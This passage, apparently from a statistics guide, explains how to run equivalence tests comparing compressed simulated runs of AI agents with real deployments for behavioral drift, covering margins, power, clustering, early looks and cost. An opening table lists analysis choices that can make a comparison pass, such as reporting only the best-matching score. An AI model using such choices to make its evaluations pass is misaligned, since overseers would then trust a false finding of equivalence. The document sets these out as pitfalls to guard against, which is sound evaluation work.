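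| Direction of the test | Test week 12 only for understated drift and pass at any margin |
| Weeks compared and the clock | Drop weeks 2 to 6, which cuts Δ̂ from 0.77 to 0.57 |
| Measure of distance | Replace the largest gap (0.50) with the average gap (0.31) |
| Confidence level | Switch from 95% to 90%, which cuts Δ̂ at week 12 from 0.57 to 0.51 |
| Deployments and exclusions | Leave out the deployments that match worst |
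| Behavioral score | Track 12 scores and report the one that matches best |

Most of these choices affect Δ̂ as much as they affect a verdict, so a laboratory without a margin needs a plan too. It can commit to publishing Δ̂ for the whole curve at 95% confidence, whatever its value.

A laboratory that tracks many scores but highlights only some of them can correct for that selection. *Post-selection inference for e-value based confidence intervals* (2022) gives a simple rule for e-value intervals. To highlight 3 of 12 scores, the laboratory multiplies its 5% error rate by 3/12 and reports intervals at 98.75% confidence. On average, no more than 5% of the highlighted intervals will then miss the true value, however the laboratory chose the scores. In the running example, this correction would raise Δ̂ at week 12 from 0.68 to 0.77 points.

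A date on the plan is weaker evidence if the laboratory already has the deployment curves, as it often will. It could adjust the simulated users until the compressed runs fit those curves, then register a margin it knows it can meet. The plan should also fix the simulator's settings, and the comparison should use deployments that nobody consulted while building the simulator.

Regulators allow a company to narrow a planned margin after seeing the results, but not to widen it. Campbell and Gustafson quote a 2001 European advisory paper on a drug trial with limits of 80% and 125%. If the interval runs from 90% to 115%, the company may claim that narrower range, but if it runs from 75% to 120%, the company may not widen the limits to fit. Campbell and Gustafson worry that this encourages companies to register the widest margin they can and tighten it later. Tightening the margin doesn't increase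 the error rate, but readers may think the tighter margin was chosen in advance, so a report should always state the registered margin next to Δ̂.

Campbell and Gustafson also argue that researchers are poorly suited to set their own margins because they benefit from publishable results. They suggest that an independent party choose the margin instead. For a drift comparison, that party could be the operator or an outside evaluator who has not seen the scores.

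Even a carefully registered margin can become inappropriate. The EMA draft warns that this may happen if the established drug performs differently from what the planners assumed. If deployments turned out to drift by only 0.4 points, for example, a margin of 0.5 would be larger than the drift. The plan can guard against this by also capping the margin at a set share, such as half, of the drift observed in the deployments.

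## How many runs and deployments does an equivalence test need?

Even a careful analysis plan can't rescue a study that is too small to pass. In an equivalence test, power is the probability of declaring equivalence when the true difference lies inside the margin. For two groups of the same size and spread whose true averages are identical, the number of curves needed in each group is approximately:

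n = 2σ²(z₁₋α + z₁₋β/₂)² / Δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between curves, α is the error rate of each one-sided test, and β is the chance of missing a true equivalence. Each z is the standard normal value with the stated share of the distribution below it. With α at 5% and power at 80% (β = 20%), the two z values are 1.645 and 1.282. The formula halves β because chance can push the observed difference too far in either direction.

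| Margin | Curves per group for 80% power |
|---|---|
| Δ = σ | 18 |
| Δ = 1.5σ | 8 |
| Δ = 2σ | 5 |

These numbers are slightly too low for small groups because the formula uses the normal distribution. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* (Shieh, 2016) gives exact results for several cases, and they exceed the formula's results by at most one curve per group.

The assumption of identical averages matters much more. In one of Shieh's cases, the required group size rises from 15 to 34 if the true difference is 45% of the margin instead of zero. When the averages differ, Δ − |δ| replaces Δ in the formula, because that is the distance from the true difference to the nearer margin. The second z becomes z₁₋β, or 0.842, because if the study fails, it will almost always fail on that side only.

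The running example has unequal spreads, so the laboratory has to work with the standard error directly. With 20 compressed runs, a margin of 0.5 points and a true difference of zero, the number of deployments n must satisfy:

0.6²/n + 0.2²/20 ≤ (0.5 / 2.926)²

This gives 14 deployments. The table repeats the calculation for other true differences.

| True difference at week 12 | Deployments for 80% power |
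|---|---|
| 0 | 14 |
| 0.15 points | 21 |
| 0.25 points | 45 |
| 0.3 points | 81 |
| 0.4 points | No number is enough with 20 compressed runs |

The observed difference was 0.3 points, so a plan for 14 deployments would be optimistic. Reducing the simulator's error to 0.15 points would save 60 deployments. Before choosing a sample size, a drift study should calculate the chance of missing equivalence at true differences of 0%, 25% and 50% of the margin, as *Demonstrating Comparability of Stability Profiles Using Statistical Equivalence Testing* did for drugs.

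The assumed standard deviation between deployments can also be wrong, since it usually comes from a small pilot. If the true value were 0.8 points instead of 0.6, power with 14 deployments would fall from 83% to 48%.

### What counts as one observation

A deployment that makes 2,000 tool calls a week produces 24,000 calls in 12 weeks, but it counts as one deployment. Its calls share the same users, tasks and memory, so we can learn more about this agent by collecting more of them, but little about how another would behave. In the running example, a single deployment's score at week 12 would differ from the average of all deployments by more than 0.5 points about 40% of the time.

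Pseudoreplication means treating repeated measurements of one unit as independent units. *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?* (Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò, 2018) surveyed animal experiments that treated parents and measured their offspring, and found pseudoreplication in 46% of the studies and correct replication in only 22%.

The 16 deployments make 32,000 calls in week 12. If the calls were independent, the standard error of the deployments' average would be about 0.08 points, but estimating it from the spread between deployments gives 0.15. A laboratory that used the smaller figure would wrongly declare equivalence about 16% of the time if the true difference were 0.5 points.

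The earlier formula for dependent agents also applies to calls from one deployment. Statisticians call its denominator, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, the design effect, where m is here the number of calls per deployment. Even a tiny correlation matters when m is large. The running example implies a ρ of only about 0.0012 between calls, but with 2,000 calls per deployment the design effect is 3.3. The 32,000 calls therefore give as much information as about 9,600 independent ones.

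When the number of clusters is fixed, some studies are impossible no matter how many observations each cluster supplies. A study is feasible only if the number of clusters per group is larger than ρ times the sample size that independent individuals would require (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011, *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*).

Their example is a trial to raise breastfeeding rates from 40% to 50%, with 20 midwifery teams in each group. If the women's outcomes were independent, the trial would need 385 women per group. If ρ is 0.005, the check gives about 2, and 22 women per team are enough. If ρ is 0.07, it gives 27, which is more than the 20 available teams, so no number of women per team would be enough to detect the change.

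The safest analysis averages each deployment's calls and treats those averages as the data. The alternative is to analyze the individual calls with standard errors that adjust for clustering, but these tend to be too small when there are few clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for cultural values in language models, reports that a nominal 5% test has a real error rate of 8% to 12% with 11 to 20 clusters.

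An experiment in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) supports the earlier advice to count a group of interacting agents as one deployment. The researchers gave copies of one model private briefs on a budget decision and let them talk in groups of eight for 30 rounds. The agents' answers to an unrelated personality questionnaire then shifted more than those of copies that got the same briefs but didn't talk.

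Treating the eight agents as independent would have overstated the effective sample size by a factor of up to 1.91. The size of this error varied between conditions, and in some the estimated correlation within groups was slightly negative, so a laboratory can't assume a standard correction.

### What more frequent scoring adds

Scoring a deployment daily instead of weekly only splits the same calls into smaller, noisier batches. Scoring more calls helps until most of the remaining uncertainty comes from differences between deployments.

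At a rate of 2.2%, a score based on 2,000 independent calls has a standard deviation of about 0.33 points from chance alone. (A standard deviation of 0.2 points, as in the compressed runs, would require at least 6,000 calls per simulated week.) If lasting differences between deployments account for the rest of the 0.6-point spread between them, two weekly scores from the same deployment have a correlation of about 0.7.

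Where the curve is flat, the laboratory could average several weeks. With a correlation of 0.7, averaging two weeks reduces the variance by 15%, four weeks by about 22%, and any number of weeks by less than 30%. *Two to five repeated measurements per patient reduced the required sample size*, a study based on a trial in rheumatic disease, similarly found that three measurements per patient cut the required number of patients by 21%, and five by 27%.

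The limit also applies to a whole curve. In *Optimal estimation of the mean function based on discretely sampled functional data*, Cai and Yuan (2011) prove that the error in an estimated average curve has two parts. The first shrinks as each curve is measured at more time points, and it shrinks quickly if the curves are smooth. The second is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of curves, and adding time points to each curve does not reduce it.

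Cai and Yuan also show that measuring different curves at different times works better when each curve has only a few scores. So a laboratory that can afford human labels for only three weeks per deployment should vary the weeks from one deployment to the next. Their result assumes smooth curves, so a drift curve with sudden jumps needs closer sampling.

### When every behavior has to pass

A laboratory may want compressed runs to match deployments on several behaviors, such as unauthorized calls, false statements and refusals. As with the weekly tests, requiring every behavior to pass needs no correction for multiple testing, but each added test is another chance to fail. The table assumes independent scores, each with the running example's spreads, a margin of 0.5 points and no true difference.

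| Behaviors that must pass | Chance that all pass with 14 deployments | Deployments for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 14 |
| 3 | 56% | 19 |
| 6 | 32% | 23 |
| 12 | 10% | 27 |

The same calculation applies to weeks along one curve. Six independent weeks would all pass 32% of the time. With a correlation of 0.7 between weeks, that rises to about 54%, and about 20 deployments would restore 80% power.

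Combining the behaviors into a single distance would avoid having to pass a separate test for each one. Bhardwaj (2026) reports that *AgentAssay*, a framework for testing whether an agent has become worse, had 86% power to detect a change when it condensed each run into a "behavioral fingerprint", while pass-or-fail scoring had none. An equivalence test instead needs power to show a match, and Boulaguiem and colleagues warn that a combined distance can dilute a large gap in one outcome among many small ones. A laboratory with too few deployments would do better to choose the one or two behaviors that matter most and make no equivalence claim about the others.

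### Checking the results early

Deployments take months, so the laboratory will want to look at the results before the last one finishes. If the true difference is exactly at the margin, a single test passes 5% of the time. If the laboratory instead tests at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first pass, its chance of wrongly declaring equivalence is about 13%, and with ten looks it is about 17%. The chance rises because random variation can make the measured difference small enough to pass at any look, and the laboratory needs only one pass to stop.

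Group-sequential methods fix the number of looks in advance and use a wider interval at each look than a single test would. The Pocock method uses the same width multiplier at every look. The O'Brien–Fleming method is very strict early on and close to an ordinary test at the last look.

Anytime-valid methods allow any number of looks at the data. They replace the confidence interval with a confidence sequence. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines this as a series of intervals that, with the stated confidence, contain the true value at all sample sizes at once. Koobs and Koning build anytime-valid equivalence tests from e-values. In their simulations, when the margin was the same in both directions, testing the squared difference gave more power than a sequential version of TOST.

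The table shows how many runs and deployments the test needs in the running example, with a margin of 0.5 points and no true difference. The numbers are upper limits because a study that can stop early has several chances to pass.

| Plan | Standard errors on each side at the last look | Deployments for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| One look | 1.65 | 14 |
| Five looks, O'Brien–Fleming | 1.75 | 15 |
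| Five looks, Pocock | 2.12 | 19 |
| Unlimited looks | 2.76 | 28 |

O'Brien–Fleming requires only one extra deployment, but its early looks are of little use here. With 3 or 6 of the 15 deployments complete, the interval would be wider than the margin, so the study could not show equivalence. Two or three late looks would make more sense. Stopping because the curves clearly don't match needs no correction, since it can't lead to a false finding of equivalence.

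The laboratory also has to count looks in completed deployments, not in messages or weeks. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (Lindon, 2026) develops anytime-valid methods for clustered data that update the result only after each complete cluster, which here is a deployment. If all the deployments start on the same day, none is complete until week 12, and sequential testing saves no time. A pass at week 4 would show that the curves match for the first four weeks, but not whether they match for the next eight.

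Early stopping saves more when trials run one after another. Bhardwaj reports that a sequential test cut the number of agent trials by 78%, but that figure comes from short test scenarios and doesn't apply to deployments that run side by side.

### More compressed runs or more deployments?

The next table compares ways of enlarging the running example's study, with a margin of 0.5 points.

| Deployments | Compressed runs | 90% interval extends | Power if the true difference is 0 | Power if it is 0.3 |
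|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 20 | 0.27 points | 85% | 34% |
| 16 | 200 | 0.26 points | 87% | 35% |
| 32 | 20 | 0.19 points | 99% | 53% |
| 64 | 20 | 0.15 points | Over 99% | 73% |
| 64 | 80 | 0.13 points | Over 99% | 81% |

As expected from the floor calculation, adding 16 deployments makes a large difference, while adding 180 compressed runs makes almost none. Extra compressed runs are worth adding only when the deployments' average is already precise.

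Shieh notes that when two groups have equal spread, the cheapest split sets the ratio of their sizes to the square root of the inverse cost ratio. When the spreads differ, this ratio is also multiplied by the ratio of standard deviations. The standard deviation for deployments is three times that for compressed runs, so at equal cost the laboratory would want three deployments per run. If a deployment cost 25 times as much as a run, it would want 3/√25, or 0.6, deployments per run.

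Compressed runs also cost money. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex agent task on a frontier model costs $5 to $15, and a run that represents 12 weeks contains many tasks.

Pairing each deployment with a replay of its recorded history may reduce the required sample size more than any change in the split, because much of the variation between deployments cancels. If both scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 points and a correlation of 0.7, their differences have a standard deviation of about 0.46 points. For a true difference of 0.3, the laboratory would then need 34 deployments instead of 81. The gain depends on the correlation, which the laboratory can estimate roughly from a few pilot pairs.

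### When the affordable study can only be inconclusive

With five deployments and the usual spread, the 90% interval would extend 0.57 points to either side of the observed difference, so the study would fail at a margin of 0.5 even if the two observed averages were identical. With six, the interval would extend 0.49 points, so the study could pass only if the averages happened to be almost identical. A laboratory should do this calculation before starting a study, and should not call the study an equivalence test if it has almost no chance of passing.

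For trials with too few clusters, Hemming and colleagues recommend accepting lower power or aiming to detect a larger difference. Accepting lower power is honest if the laboratory reports it. In an equivalence test, aiming for a larger difference would mean widening a justified margin to suit the study, which the EMA calls poor practice. It is better to make the study feasible by pairing, using a better simulator or making a claim about fewer behaviors.

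If none of these is enough, the study can still estimate the difference, and the laboratory should report the interval and the smallest margin at which the test would pass. Until more data arrive, the operator should plan for the far end of the interval and should not replace real observation with compressed runs in any decision that depends on the margin.

A study too small to pass an equivalence test can still be useful to others if researchers publish the score of each deployment. For example, five laboratories with six deployments each would be unlikely to pass on their own. If they ran the same agent on the same type of work and used the same score, their pooled 30 deployments and 20 compressed runs would give an interval of about 0.20 points to either side.
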